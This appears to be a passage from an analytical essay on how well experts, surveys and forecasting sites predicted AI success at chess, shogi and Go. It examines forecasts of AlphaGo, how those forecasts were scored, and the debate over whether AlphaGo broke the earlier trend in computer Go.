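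Hsu expected a machine to win at Go by Deep Blue's method, a very fast search of nearly all continuations, but AlphaGo won with a selective search and a learned evaluation. He was right that much more computing power would matter, though it helped in a way he had not foreseen. A reader who rejected his forecast in 2007 because alpha-beta search seemed unsuited to Go would have had a sound technical objection but would have predicted the date less accurately.

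### A show of hands in 2012

In June 2012, during a panel discussion at the Association for Computing Machinery's celebration of Alan Turing's centenary, someone asked Ken Thompson when computers would beat people at Go. He described the chess forecasts from around 1980, warned against optimism and gave a very pessimistic answer.

The moderator then asked the audience to vote, starting at 90 years and going down in steps of ten. A fair number of hands went up at ten years. When he asked who thought it would take less than ten, only one man responded, and people laughed. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than four years later.

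Because the question was ambiguous, the show of hands doesn't establish that one person in a room full of famous computer scientists got the answer right. The moderator seems to have meant "within 90 years", so anyone who raised a hand at 90 could also have expected the result much sooner. Some of the audience apparently understood "about 90 years from now", because new hands went up at 50. The people who raised their hands at ten years were right if they meant "within ten years", but their prediction was about six years too late if they meant 2022.

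Some people may also have lowered their hands at "less than ten" because they took it to mean "very soon". Many never raised a hand, perhaps because they had no opinion. The audience also heard the longest times first, just after Thompson's warning, which probably pushed their answers toward later dates.

His story was an odd basis for that warning, because although he remembered the other participants in 1980 as too optimistic, his own forecast was fourteen years too pessimistic.

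The man who voted for less than ten years based his prediction on several recent advances, including computer analysis of facial expressions. His answer was the best in the room, but his argument for it was poor, because reading faces has nothing to do with playing Go.

### The last forecasts before AlphaGo

Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search to Go in 2006 and wrote the program Crazy Stone. In 2014 he told *Wired* that it might take ten years for a program to beat the best players, an estimate that proved seven or eight years too late, though he added that he didn't like making predictions.

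Two months before the *Wired* article, Crazy Stone had beaten the professional Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone handicap. At the old rate of one stone a year, programs would have closed that gap by 2018. Coulom's answer implied that it would take more than twice as long, which was not absurd after two years of slower progress.

Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, predicted that superhuman Go would take five years at most. Brundage (2016) recalls in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that Bowling gave him this estimate at a conference in early 2015.

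Brundage also reports that a meeting of game AI specialists at about that time generally agreed that Google or another company could speed up progress in Go with a concerted effort. This forecast had no date, but it included the condition that Levy later said he had overlooked. Predicting when a program will reach superhuman play requires judging both how hard the game is and whether someone will pay for a serious attempt. The 2008 shogi plan went wrong partly because the expected money never came, whereas Go received more funding than most people had expected.

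### Whether experts are too optimistic

The table uses the match dates for chess and Go. It uses Ponanza's 2013 win over Shinichi Sato for the yearbook answers and its 2017 win over the Meijin for the two later shogi forecasts.

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Outcome | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1957 | Chess champion by 1967 | 1997 | −30 |
| McCarthy and Michie | 1968 | Program beats Levy at chess by 1978 | 1989 | −11 |
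| Ken Thompson | About 1980 | Chess champion in 2011 | 1997 | +14 |
| Levy | 1980s | Chess champion in 1997 | 1997 | 0 |
| Kasparov | 1988 | No chess grandmaster loses before 2000 | 1988 | At least +12 |
| Kurzweil | 1990 | Chess champion in 1998 | 1997 | +1 |
| Deep Thought team | 1990 | Chess champion perhaps by 1992 | 1997 | −5 |
| Moriuchi | 1996 | Shogi professional loses in 2010 | 2013 | −3 |
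| Habu | 1996 | Shogi professional loses in 2015 | 2013 | +2 |
| Yonenaga | 1996 | Shogi professional never loses | 2013 | Wrong |
| Information Processing Society | 2008 | Top shogi player loses by 2010 | 2017 | −7 |
| Matsubara | After the 2010 match | Top shogi player beatable by 2015 | 2017 | −2, or right on the society's judgement |
| Hut | 1997 | Go in a hundred years or more | 2016 or 2017 | About +80 |
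| Levy | After 1994 | Go champion around 2035 | 2016 or 2017 | +18 or +19 |
| Hsu | 2007 | Go champion by 2017 | 2016 or 2017 | Right |
| Coulom | 2014 | Go in perhaps ten years | 2016 or 2017 | +7 or +8 |
| Bowling | 2015 | Go by 2020 | 2016 or 2017 | Right |

Expert forecasts erred in both directions, although people often say that AI experts are always too optimistic. The two chess forecasts from before 1970 were too optimistic, but the later ones fall on both sides of the true date. In shogi, the professionals disagreed with each other by decades, while the programmers expected success somewhat too soon. None of the Go forecasts in the table was too early, but Yamashita's extrapolation was, by a year or two.

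A forecaster's occupation seems to matter as well. Among the professional players, only Moriuchi named a date that was too early. Programmers and researchers erred in both directions, perhaps because they know the obstacles well but also need to interest sponsors in overcoming them. The evidence is too weak to confirm that occupation matters, because there are only seventeen forecasts and they were chosen for being well known.

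Earlier disappointments may explain some of the pessimism about Go. Muehlhauser finds that after about 1973 AI researchers had learned from the field's early failed predictions and guarded against making new ones. Thompson passed on this lesson in 2012. Expecting a result later than people predict helps correct for optimism, but it increases the error when their predictions are already too cautious.

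Several of these forecasters predicted a wait of ten years. Simon said ten in 1957, and it took 40. McCarthy and Michie bet on ten in 1968, and it took 21. Hsu said ten in 2007, and it took about nine. Coulom said ten in 2014, and it took about two. Because the forecast stayed the same while the actual wait shrank by a factor of twenty, it contained almost no information about the date. Hsu gave technical reasons for his figure, but his success looks less impressive given that the others chose the same figure and were wrong.

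### Which forecasts people remember

After the Fan Hui match, DeepMind staff and others said that experts had expected such a win to take another decade or more. Brundage objected that nobody had surveyed the experts rigorously and that the claim rested on selected quotations. He and others had publicly called Coulom's view too pessimistic before the result was announced. Bowling's answer also showed that informed people disagreed.

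Choosing which forecasts to quote can make unbiased forecasts look heavily biased. Suppose that ten experts each name a year, and that their answers form a bell curve centered on the true date, with a standard deviation of ten years. The latest of the ten answers will typically be about 15 years too late, and the earliest about 15 years too early. A journalist who wants to show how astonishing a breakthrough was will quote the latest, and a writer on AI hype will quote the earliest.

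The quotations may be inaccurate. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser found serious errors elsewhere in the article.

Brundage's counterexamples have the same weakness as the quotations he criticises. He published them in March 2016, when the Fan Hui match was already widely known, and Bowling's answer comes from a private conversation. Hsu's article supports the objection better because it was published in 2007.

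Even so, selective quotation doesn't fully explain the pessimistic predictions. Coulom was one of the world's most accomplished Go programmers and an obvious person for a reporter to ask, whatever his views. Selection is less of a concern with the 1996 yearbook, in which many professionals answered the same question, although the answers people still repeat are the striking ones.

### Whether expertise helps

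Research on forecasts of human-level AI gives a discouraging picture of expert judgement. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 dated predictions made since 1950. Of the 62 from experts, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 from journalists, writers and amateurs. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. After Armstrong and colleagues excluded dates beyond 2100, experts disagreed about as widely as non-experts, with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years respectively.

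These numbers show disagreement more directly than inaccuracy, since most of the predicted dates had not yet passed. But if forecasts are decades apart, most of them must be badly wrong. The predictions are also less independent than they look. About 70% of the individual AI forecasts in a collection Muehlhauser examined came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

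Armstrong and colleagues draw on studies of many professions to list the conditions in which experts judge well. Experts do better when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks, can analyse the problem objectively and can divide it into parts. Progress in board games should be easier to predict, because ratings and annual tournaments gave game programmers many of these conditions. Programmers found out within months if they had misjudged how strong the next version would be. But feedback on predictions of when programs would beat the champion took decades, and came only once for each game.

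Armstrong and colleagues also find that explicit models tend to outperform judgement, and that experts often do better if they write down their criteria and let a simple model produce the answer. Kurzweil's chess forecast and Yamashita's Go forecast both fit this advice, though Bostrom's error shows that a model can still give a wrong answer if the gap in strength between computers and humans is estimated badly.

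Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish goals that need only "grind", meaning more work and money applied to known methods, from goals that need insight. People can estimate fairly well how long grind will take, but nobody knows when a new idea will arrive. By the 1980s chess needed mostly grind, because programmers had a method that improved with faster computers. Go still needed at least two new ideas, Monte Carlo tree search and neural networks that could evaluate a position.

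Levy's two forecasts come close to a controlled comparison, because he based both on the same experience of working on game programs for almost all his adult life. By his account, he predicted the exact year in chess, where he was extending a method that already worked. In Go he was wrong by nearly two decades, because he assumed that programmers would have to get their knowledge of the game from experts who could not explain it.

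## What surveys and forecasting sites predicted

Rémi Coulom said in 2014 that Go might take another ten years, but he gave no probability and named no match that would settle the question. Surveys and forecasting sites collect more specific predictions. The organisers fix the wording of a question, each participant gives a probability or a year by which the event has a given probability, and the organisers combine the answers. On a forecasting site, the question also has a closing date. Afterwards, someone rules the answer yes or no, and the site scores the participants.

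A common measure is the Brier score. For a question with a yes or no answer it is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the probability a forecaster gave to "yes", and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Forecasters average this over many questions, and a lower average is better. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. If the event happens, a forecast of 65% scores 0.12 and a forecast of 5% scores 0.90.

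### AlphaGo on two forecasting sites

Metaculus is a site where anyone can register and forecast. In December 2015 a user named Adrian opened a question about Go, *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015). AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui was secret until late January, so the forecasts from the question's first month show what outsiders expected before they knew about it.

Forecasters gave a win over a professional in 2016 a probability of about 30%, according to the Astral Codex Ten post *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), though a later online discussion gives a figure nearer 20%. The probability rose to 90% after DeepMind's announcement and was still 90% when the question closed on 1 March with 131 forecasters. The post attributes the remaining 10% to a debate over whether the Fan Hui match was official enough to count. That match could not have counted either way,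 because it took place in 2015 and the question was about 2016. A positive resolution still required another win over a professional, which came in the Lee Sedol match.

A forecast of 20% or 30% covered only one calendar year, so it was less pessimistic than it looks in hindsight. If the chance had stayed the same every year, a win would have become as likely as not by the end of 2017 at 30% a year, or by early 2019 at 20%. Both dates are much sooner than Coulom's ten years, although he was talking about the best players and the question required only a win over a professional.

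Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) drew 571 forecasters, more than three times the site's average. On 8 March, the day before the first game, they gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, a figure that had hardly changed since early February. The Metaculus forecast was 64%. The final forecast of 98% now shown on the Good Judgment Open page dates from 12 March, when AlphaGo had already won two games.

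Both crowds favored the correct outcome, but only slightly. If the games were independent, a 65% chance of winning a five-game match corresponds to a 58% chance of winning each game, or a lead of about 56 Elo points. The forecasters thus considered AlphaGo and Lee nearly equal, and AlphaGo won 4–1.

Forecasters changed their minds quickly. After Lee Sedol lost the first two games, Metaculus users gave him a 25% chance on the question *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?*, or about 9% per game. Lee won the fourth game. The forecast may have been an overreaction to his two losses, but events with a 25% chance happen a quarter of the time. On Metaculus' *Will a human beat AlphaGo in 2017?* (2017), 181 forecasters ended at 1%, and they were right, since Ke Jie lost all three of his games that May.

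Go players expected a different result from the Lee match. *Predict AlphaGo on Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China*, a Go forum thread by pookpooi and daal, records a January 2016 poll in which 71% of voters picked Lee. That figure measures how many voters favored Lee, not how likely they thought he was to win. If every voter had given him a 55% chance, all of them would have picked him.

### What superforecasters said

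Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, later cited AlphaGo as a case of poor prediction by superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for people with unusually good forecasting records. Yudkowsky remembered them giving AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee, and said he had agreed and bet money on it.

Another participant in the discussion checked the records, found the 65% and 64%, and called the statement false. The Metaculus page also had a histogram of individual forecasts. A fair number of people had chosen 20%, but more than 80% of forecasters had chosen a higher figure.

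Yudkowsky replied that both sites are open to everyone and that he had meant superforecasters. As an example, he linked to a Good Judgment Open thread that he thought he might have read at the time. In it, a superforecaster gave AlphaGo a 10% chance of winning, then 5%, and ranked this among his five most confident forecasts out of about fifty.

He reasoned that Fan Hui, a 2 dan professional, would be lucky to win one even game in ten against Lee, yet had won two informal games against AlphaGo. Chess programs had taken nine years to go from beating an International Master to beating Kasparov, and AlphaGo had only five months to improve. He also noted that a professional commentator had pointed out typical computer weaknesses in AlphaGo's play.

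The comparison with chess was the weak point, because professional ranks in Go are so close together that Fan Hui's and Lee's were only about two and a third amateur stones apart.

Another user raised a better objection, which needed no knowledge of Go. The user argued that DeepMind presumably thought its chances were well above 5%, because it had offered a million-dollar prize and chosen to play in March when it could have waited until April or May. The superforecaster replied that he did not want to read too much into DeepMind's actions.

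This thread confirms that one superforecaster was very pessimistic. Nobody in the later discussion gave a figure for superforecasters as a group, so Yudkowsky's recollection could still be right about them, but it has little support. Another participant defended Yudkowsky's broader point by noting that forecasts did jump from about 20% to 90%, but in January instead of March. Those forecasts were for a win over any professional in 2016, not a win over Lee.

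### A Go question with a limit on practice

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, rather than of volunteers like those on forecasting sites. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 responded. For each of 32 milestones, a random subset of respondents estimated when it would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to.

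The Go milestone was to "defeat the best Go players", with the program "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". According to the survey question, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and Lee Sedol about 50,000 in his life. A program would therefore have to learn from about one two-thousandth as many games as AlphaGo. The 42 researchers who answered gave even odds of this happening within 17.6 years, by early 2034.

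*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* ranked sixteenth among the most discussed articles of 2017 on a list by Altmetric, a company that tracks mentions of research. Its survey item on Go limited the number of training games a program could use. The researchers surveyed answered in May and June 2016, at least seven weeks after the Lee match, and the item mentioned AlphaGo. Some press reports left out the limit and presented the item as a forecast that programs would need many more years to beat people at Go at all, which would mean that AlphaGo had proved the experts wrong by more than a decade. Lubin's *Experts Predict When A.I. Will Beat Humans In Everything* printed the full wording, which was enough to prevent the mistake.

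The survey's Go question was about learning efficiency, meaning how much skill a program gains from a given number of games, so the survey contains no forecast of superhuman Go in the usual sense. A laboratory that only wants a strong player has little reason to pursue this efficiency, because it can easily generate more games through self-play. The milestone could therefore go unmet for years even if it were feasible.

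### How the game forecasts turned out

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) compared the 2016 forecasts with events up to 1 January 2022. The forecasts implied that 3.92 milestones would be reached by then, with a 95% interval from 1 to 7. Zhang and colleagues counted two, but the difference is not statistically significant.

Both of the milestones counted were games, and both were reached earlier than the surveyed researchers had predicted. Pluribus beat top players at Texas hold 'em poker in July 2019, about two years before the date by which the researchers gave even odds of success. DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on Atari video games in March 2020, which the researchers had given even odds of happening by late 2033. In a later survey by Zhang and colleagues, conducted mostly in autumn 2019, about half a year before the Agent57 result, respondents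 gave even odds for Atari by 2024.

Fewer milestones than expected had come true by 2022, but those that had were early. Both can be true because the list of successes included only milestones already reached. An item with an even-odds date of 2033 could be on that list only if it came early. Late items were still missing, including some that respondents had expected soon.

The 13-year error for Atari also depends on how one combines the answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each respondent's answers and averaged the curves, which reached a 50% chance in 2025, 8.8 years away. Zhang and colleagues used the same answers but took the median of the curves' parameters, and got 2033. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* instead reports the median answer to the question of when the chance would reach 50%.

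The table gives the even-odds year by each method, then the year from a 2022 repeat of the survey, which Alexander also reports. Each year in the first column is mid-2016 plus the published number of years.

| Milestone | Grace and colleagues | Alexander | Zhang and colleagues | 2022 survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 | 2021 | 2027 | Met in 2019 |
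| Beat the best at Angry Birds | 2019 | 2020 | 2020 | 2024 | Not met by 2023 |
| Beat the best at StarCraft II | 2022 | 2020 | – | 2025 | Not met by 2023 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 2023 | 2021 | – | 2027 | Not met by 2023 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2026 | 2033 | 2027 | Met in 2020, or not by 2023 |
| Match a novice at a random game after 10 minutes | 2028 | 2026 | – | 2032 | Not met by 2023 |
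| Beat the best at Go with human amounts of practice | 2034 | 2024 | – | 2032 | Not met by 2023 |

Answers from one set of respondents give dates for Go almost ten years apart, partly because Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year in which an event would reach a given probability, and others for the probability after a given number of years. The two questions should give matching answers but often don't. Levermore (2023) gives an example from outside games in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. When respondents were asked how long it would take for a program to have an even chance of writing a top-forty song, the median answer was ten years, but when others were asked for the chance within ten years, the median was 27.5%.

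The graders also disagree about Atari. Alexander marked that milestone as unmet, perhaps because his list describes the opponents as the best human players, while the survey required only that a program outperform professional game testers.

The StarCraft milestone was nearly met. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of players on the European server but did not beat the very best. The clearest failure was the forecast for Angry Birds, a video game in which players knock down towers with a catapult. Respondents expected it to be the first of all 32 milestones to be met, but by 2023 it was the only one that Alexander found outside their 90% range. Zhang and colleagues note that no large laboratory had seriously attempted it, so respondents might have been right that it was feasible even though nobody had done it. The organisers of the Angry Birds competition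 doubt this because they think current learning methods are poorly suited to the game.

### The same wait six years later

When Grace repeated the survey in 2022, with the same wording and mostly new respondents, the forecasts for games got worse. The median respondent expected a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, eight years after Pluribus had met that standard. Respondents may have assumed that poker was still an open problem because it was on the list. But they also predicted that several milestones outside games would take four to ten years, and Alexander's judges thought ChatGPT met those three months after the survey.

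Alexander suspects that many respondents picked a wait that sounded reasonable for a problem of that difficulty, whatever the year. Between the two surveys, the predicted dates for all the milestones moved later by a median of three years. For the seven games in the table and a related item on explaining a program's moves, the median shift was five and a half years, nearly as long as the six or so years between the surveys. The predicted wait for the Go item rose from eight and a half years to ten.

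Moving a date back is sensible when a milestone has failed to arrive, as with Angry Birds. It makes no sense for poker.

Levermore's grading of the 2016 survey was more favourable. He judged that respondents had expected about nine of the 32 milestones by February 2023 and that ten had happened, though he thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19, and the score would have been worse if every predicted wait had been 50% longer (0.27) or a third shorter (0.26). He thought AI had progressed more slowly than the researchers expected at playing games and faster at writing text and code.

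Knowing which milestones were easier improved the researchers' score only slightly. Someone who knew only that about nine of the 32 milestones were due, and gave each a 28% chance, would have scored about 0.22 given that ten were achieved. Another version of Levermore's grading gives the researchers 0.21, which is almost no improvement. However, Levermore's method worsens their score by rounding most of their probabilities down.

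Nobody seems to have published a new grading of the game items since 2023. By October 2026, the even-odds dates in Alexander's list for 2016 had passed for all of them, so a new grading would be a better test than either earlier one.

### How many questions a test of calibration needs

Forecasters are calibrated if events happen as often as their probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance occur. One result cannot show whether forecasters are calibrated. AlphaGo's win over Lee is consistent with a crowd's 65% forecast being exactly right, but also with the right forecast having been 90%.

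Telling whether a crowd's 65% forecasts come true 65% or 80% of the time requires about forty such forecasts on independent questions. Most of the AlphaGo questions depended on one unknown, how strong the program was in the spring of 2016, so they were not independent, and counting them separately would exaggerate the evidence.

The survey milestones have the same problem. In Levermore's grading, only seven milestones had reached the 50% mark but not the 90% mark. If the true chance of each was 50%, two to five of them would come true 88% of the time. If it was 70%, this would still happen 67% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' count is no more decisive. With 3.92 milestones expected, a perfectly calibrated group would see two or fewer about a quarter of the time, even if the milestones were independent.

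Metaculus has a longer record. Alexander reports that the forecaster Vasco Grilo compared the site's forecasts on 1,373 resolved yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI, with a simple rule that estimates an event's chance from how often it has happened before. The site beat the rule by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on those about AI. Its AI forecasts were therefore useful, but less so than its other forecasts. Alexander notes that the AI questions may have been harder.

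## Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

Some writers treat AlphaGo as the clearest sudden jump in the history of game programs, while others see it as roughly what the trend in Go had implied. They are often addressing different questions: whether the champion lost earlier than the trend implied, how far the program then surpassed the champion, and whether any jump remains after allowing for the size of DeepMind's computers and team.

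### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted. It measures the size by how many years early the progress came. If a measure stood at P₀ in the year t₀, had been rising by r a year, and reaches P₁ in the year t₁, the discontinuity is

D = (P₁ − P₀) / r − (t₁ − t₀)

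Suppose the last measurement was 600 units, progress had been two units a year, and five years later a new machine reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was regular enough for the new point to lie clearly outside it. Whether the trend was regular enough is a matter of judgement.

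Some people don't subtract the time a jump took. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* counts all the years of past progress that a jump equals, so a 2007 jump in chess ratings comes to a bit over five years. This is probably the same jump that comes to four years on the Swedish list after subtracting the year it took. Subtracting matters more for Go, where people compare programs five years apart.

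In the AI Impacts collection, 20 of 38 trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, although the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive. Chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 had no jump of more than ten years, and neither did image recognition in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won the field's main competition by a wide margin. The collection's 21 case studies do not include Go, so the estimates for AlphaGo come from people who were arguing about it.

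### How early the champion lost

When DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui in January 2016, Yudkowsky wrote that it was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go, and he credited the observation to DeepMind's paper. But DeepMind's claim was about what experts had expected. Coulom had predicted that it would take ten years, while the trend of one stone a year reached the level of the best humans in 2015, and a slower version reached it in late 2016 or early 2017. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke Jie in 2017, in line with the long trend.

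The answer changes slightly if the forecast starts from the programs of 2014. Those programs had improved slowly for two years, and Crazy Stone still needed a four-stone handicap against a professional, so the forecast would have had programs overtaking the human champion in 2018. The champion lost one or two years before that. Brundage thinks AlphaGo may have been a few years ahead of schedule, but none of these estimates is close to ten years.

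Yudkowsky also cited AlphaGo's record against other Go programs. It won 99.8% of those games, which the Elo formula converts to a lead of about 1,080 points over the average opponent. A score so close to 100% gives only an imprecise estimate of the lead, since one more loss in every 500 games would lower the estimate by about 120 points. The lead was clearly large, but the score alone doesn't show how much of it came from better software and how much from better hardware.

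His later argument is about speed. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, a post mainly about his disagreement with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky (2017) points out that Go programs went in two years from "nobody has come close to winning against a professional" to being so far ahead that DeepMind was losing interest in the game. He admits that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and that he lost money betting against it.

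The starting point in this description makes the distance sound greater than it was. Professional grades are so close together that a program that improves by a few stones can go from losing to every professional to beating them all. The end point is harder to explain this way, because AlphaGo Zero went much further than the few stones needed to pass the champion.

The match with Lee gave little idea of how far above the human level AlphaGo played. After the second game, Yudkowsky (2016) observed in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that the games had looked evenly matched to human players, although AlphaGo won them. He suspected that play far above the human level might look like that. When AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added a note that the loss at least partly invalidated the argument, and that people might not know for several years what truly superhuman Go looked like.

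### The same program on one graphics processor

Brundage wrote his analysis before the Lee match, and most of it concerns hardware. DeepMind had tested many versions of AlphaGo that ran the same program on different machines. According to Brundage, the smallest version was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, the best earlier programs, and possibly no stronger than the newest version of Zen. The largest ran on a far bigger cluster than earlier Go programmers had reported using.

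| Program | Processors | Graphics processors |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | Slightly fewer than 48 | None |
| Facebook's darkfmcts3, largest version | 8 | 64 |
| AlphaGo, smallest version tested | 48 | 1 |
| AlphaGo, version in DeepMind's main comparison with rivals | 48 | 8 |
| AlphaGo against Fan Hui | 1,202 | 176 |
| AlphaGo, largest version tested | 1,920 | 280 |

According to figures from computer-go.info, the machine AlphaGo used against Fan Hui was a little under two-thirds the size of the largest one, so Brundage's totals of 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs overstate the hardware it used to beat a professional.

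The difference hardly affects his argument. Between the smallest and the largest version, AlphaGo's rating rose from about 2200 to well over 3000, while the number of graphics processors doubled about eight times. Each doubling therefore added roughly 100 points, as Grace had found for earlier programs that used Monte Carlo tree search. At that rate, the machine that beat Fan Hui was only about 70 points weaker than the largest.

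DeepMind could raise AlphaGo's Elo rating from 2200 to over 3000 by adding machines, without changing the program. That is the difference between a strong amateur and a professional.

Brundage also used the relation between hardware and rating to make a forecast. DeepMind had tested the versions at two seconds per move. He extended the relation to about five minutes per move, closer to the conditions in Seoul, and got a rating of around 3500, about Lee's level. He assumed that extra thinking time would help as much at high ratings as it had at lower ones, and he did not account for five months of improvements to the program. He concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning, but did not give a probability. His forecast was still better than those of the two crowds, which put the chance at about 65%.

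Hardware explains only part of AlphaGo's strength. DeepMind reported that without search, choosing each move from the current position alone, AlphaGo's networks could play about as well as the best Monte Carlo programs, which simulated thousands of games for each move. Matching those programs with far less computing during play was a large gain in software. Brundage thought this was one of the most interesting findings in the paper.

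It is also unclear how well Crazy Stone or Zen would have played with 280 graphics processors. Brundage suggested running them on a cluster of comparable size. Without such a test, the closest thing to an equal-hardware comparison uses AlphaGo's smallest version, which still had a graphics processor that Crazy Stone didn't use.

AlphaGo Zero weakens the hardware explanation further. It ran on four tensor processing units, Google's own chips for neural networks, and was stronger than every earlier version. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that a simpler and better design produced the gain. He grants that the chips were not generally available, which could be one reason nobody else could build the program.

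AlphaGo Zero can play on four chips, but training it took far more, so some of the computing had moved from the match to the months before it. AlphaGo Zero and the version before it used so much computing in training that they lie well above the trend for record-setting AI models of their time.

### Rivals, data and a larger team

Rival Go programs had started using neural networks too. According to computer-go.info, Go programmers began to consider these networks late in 2014, and they are very effective. Facebook's darkfmcts3, which only one or two people worked on, reached a solid 5 dan on the KGS server, two or three dan above its level a few months earlier. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen briefly ranked at about 7 dan on KGS, reportedly because its programmers had added neural networks.

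Yudkowsky argues, in a 2021 passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, that AlphaGo added very little to earlier AI techniques but still broke the trend in performance. He says its technical forerunners would not form a smooth series on a graph of Go strength. The two rivals partly fill that gap, since they combined similar techniques and were stronger than the programs of 2014 but weaker than AlphaGo.

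DeepMind may have brought the champion's defeat forward by only a year or two. Zen had reached 7 dan on a server, which is two stones below a top professional on Wedd's scale. At the old rate of a stone a year, it would have closed the gap in early 2018, or sooner if networks had kept helping as much as they did that winter. This estimate is rough, because server ranks can overstate a program's strength and Zen held this one only briefly.

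Brundage argues that a fair comparison must also account for data and effort. AlphaGo learned from a large collection of human games played on KGS. Between 15 and 20 people worked on it, more than on any earlier Go program he knew of and about as many as on Deep Blue. David Silver and Aja Huang, two of its leading researchers, had long worked on computer Go. DeepMind also hired Fan Hui to help.

On this view, AlphaGo exceeded a trend set by small teams with little computing power, and a forecaster should expect a large team with a lot of computing power to do better. Brundage doesn't say how much better. He thinks it unclear whether AlphaGo departed from a trend adjusted for these factors, because hardly anyone was modelling such trends.

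The adjustment explains the jump, but the jump still appears when progress is plotted by date. To predict in 2014 what year the champion would lose, a forecaster needed to know when a rich company would take up Go, and the trend contained no information about that. The adjustment is essential for judging how good DeepMind's ideas were, though, because without it the ideas would be credited with gains that came from the budget.

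### Christiano's estimate

In September 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the numbers in a written discussion with Yudkowsky. They disagreed about whether AI in general would advance gradually or suddenly, and Yudkowsky had been using AlphaGo as an example of sudden progress.

Christiano first measured progress in handicap stones. He put the best programs of 2012 at 4 to 5 amateur dan, and the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui at 4 to 5 stones above them. He attributed one of those stones to extra computing during play. The trend was about a stone a year, so this version was close to it. AlphaGo Zero then gained about eight more stones. After deducting three stones for computing, he estimated that AlphaGo Zero was perhaps six years ahead of the trend.

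Yudkowsky doubted that stones were a fair measure, so Christiano did the calculation again in Elo points. DeepMind treated one stone as 230 points. He took the earlier rate of progress as about 200 points a year and read from DeepMind's graph that its best program was about 3,200 points above the 2012 level:

3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress

16 − 5 = 11 years ahead of schedule

He calls the program AlphaZero, but the graph comes from the October 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, so five years is the right interval.

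He then corrected the estimate for better hardware during play, which accounted for at least two years, and for the use of ratings from games between versions of the same program, which exaggerate differences at the top. This brought it to between seven and nine years. In a later addition he said his best guess, all things considered, was probably ten years, which he agreed was a lot more than the five he had earlier given for DeepMind's lead over its nearest competitors. He did not explain why his best guess was higher than the corrected estimate.

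If the last eight stones are worth 230 points each, they add up to 1,840 points, or about nine years of progress in the two years after the Fan Hui match. That added about seven years to the lead, and the other four or so had built up between 2012 and October 2015. A forecaster who cared only about the date of the champion's defeat could have ignored most of the jump, because it happened at a level of play that no human had reached.

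The result depends heavily on the earlier rate, which nobody had measured directly in Elo points. Christiano's figures are slightly inconsistent, since one stone a year at 230 points a stone is 230 points a year. The actual gain from 1997 to 2011 was closer to 0.7 stones a year, or about 160 points. The table repeats his calculation with each rate, before any corrections.

| Earlier rate, in Elo points a year | Years of progress in 3,200 points | Years ahead in 2017 |
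|---|---|---|
| 230 | 14 | 9 |
| 200 | 16 | 11 |
| 160 | 20 | 15 |

The 84 points a year that Thompson and colleagues found would give 33 years. But their line is fitted to widely scattered ratings, including AlphaGo's own. Part of the disagreement may come from converting stones to Elo points, because a stone is probably worth fewer points among weak players than among strong ones. If so, the early programs gained less than 200 points a year, and AlphaGo Zero was further ahead than Christiano thought.

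The starting level is uncertain too. Zen had reached 6 dan on KGS by 2012, a stone or two above his figure, which would shorten the lead by one or two years. But Zen earned that rank in fast games, and Yudkowsky suspected that claims about the early programs depended on such narrow conditions. He considered the jump from 5 dan amateur to 9 dan professional in four years enormous, regardless of how the graph looked.

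### Whether the measure was chosen in hindsight

Yudkowsky complained more generally that someone looking back can try one measure after another until the past looks smooth. He asked what the graph for chess would look like if its vertical axis showed handicaps in pawns. He also asked whether professional grades in Go were close together in Elo points or only in stones.

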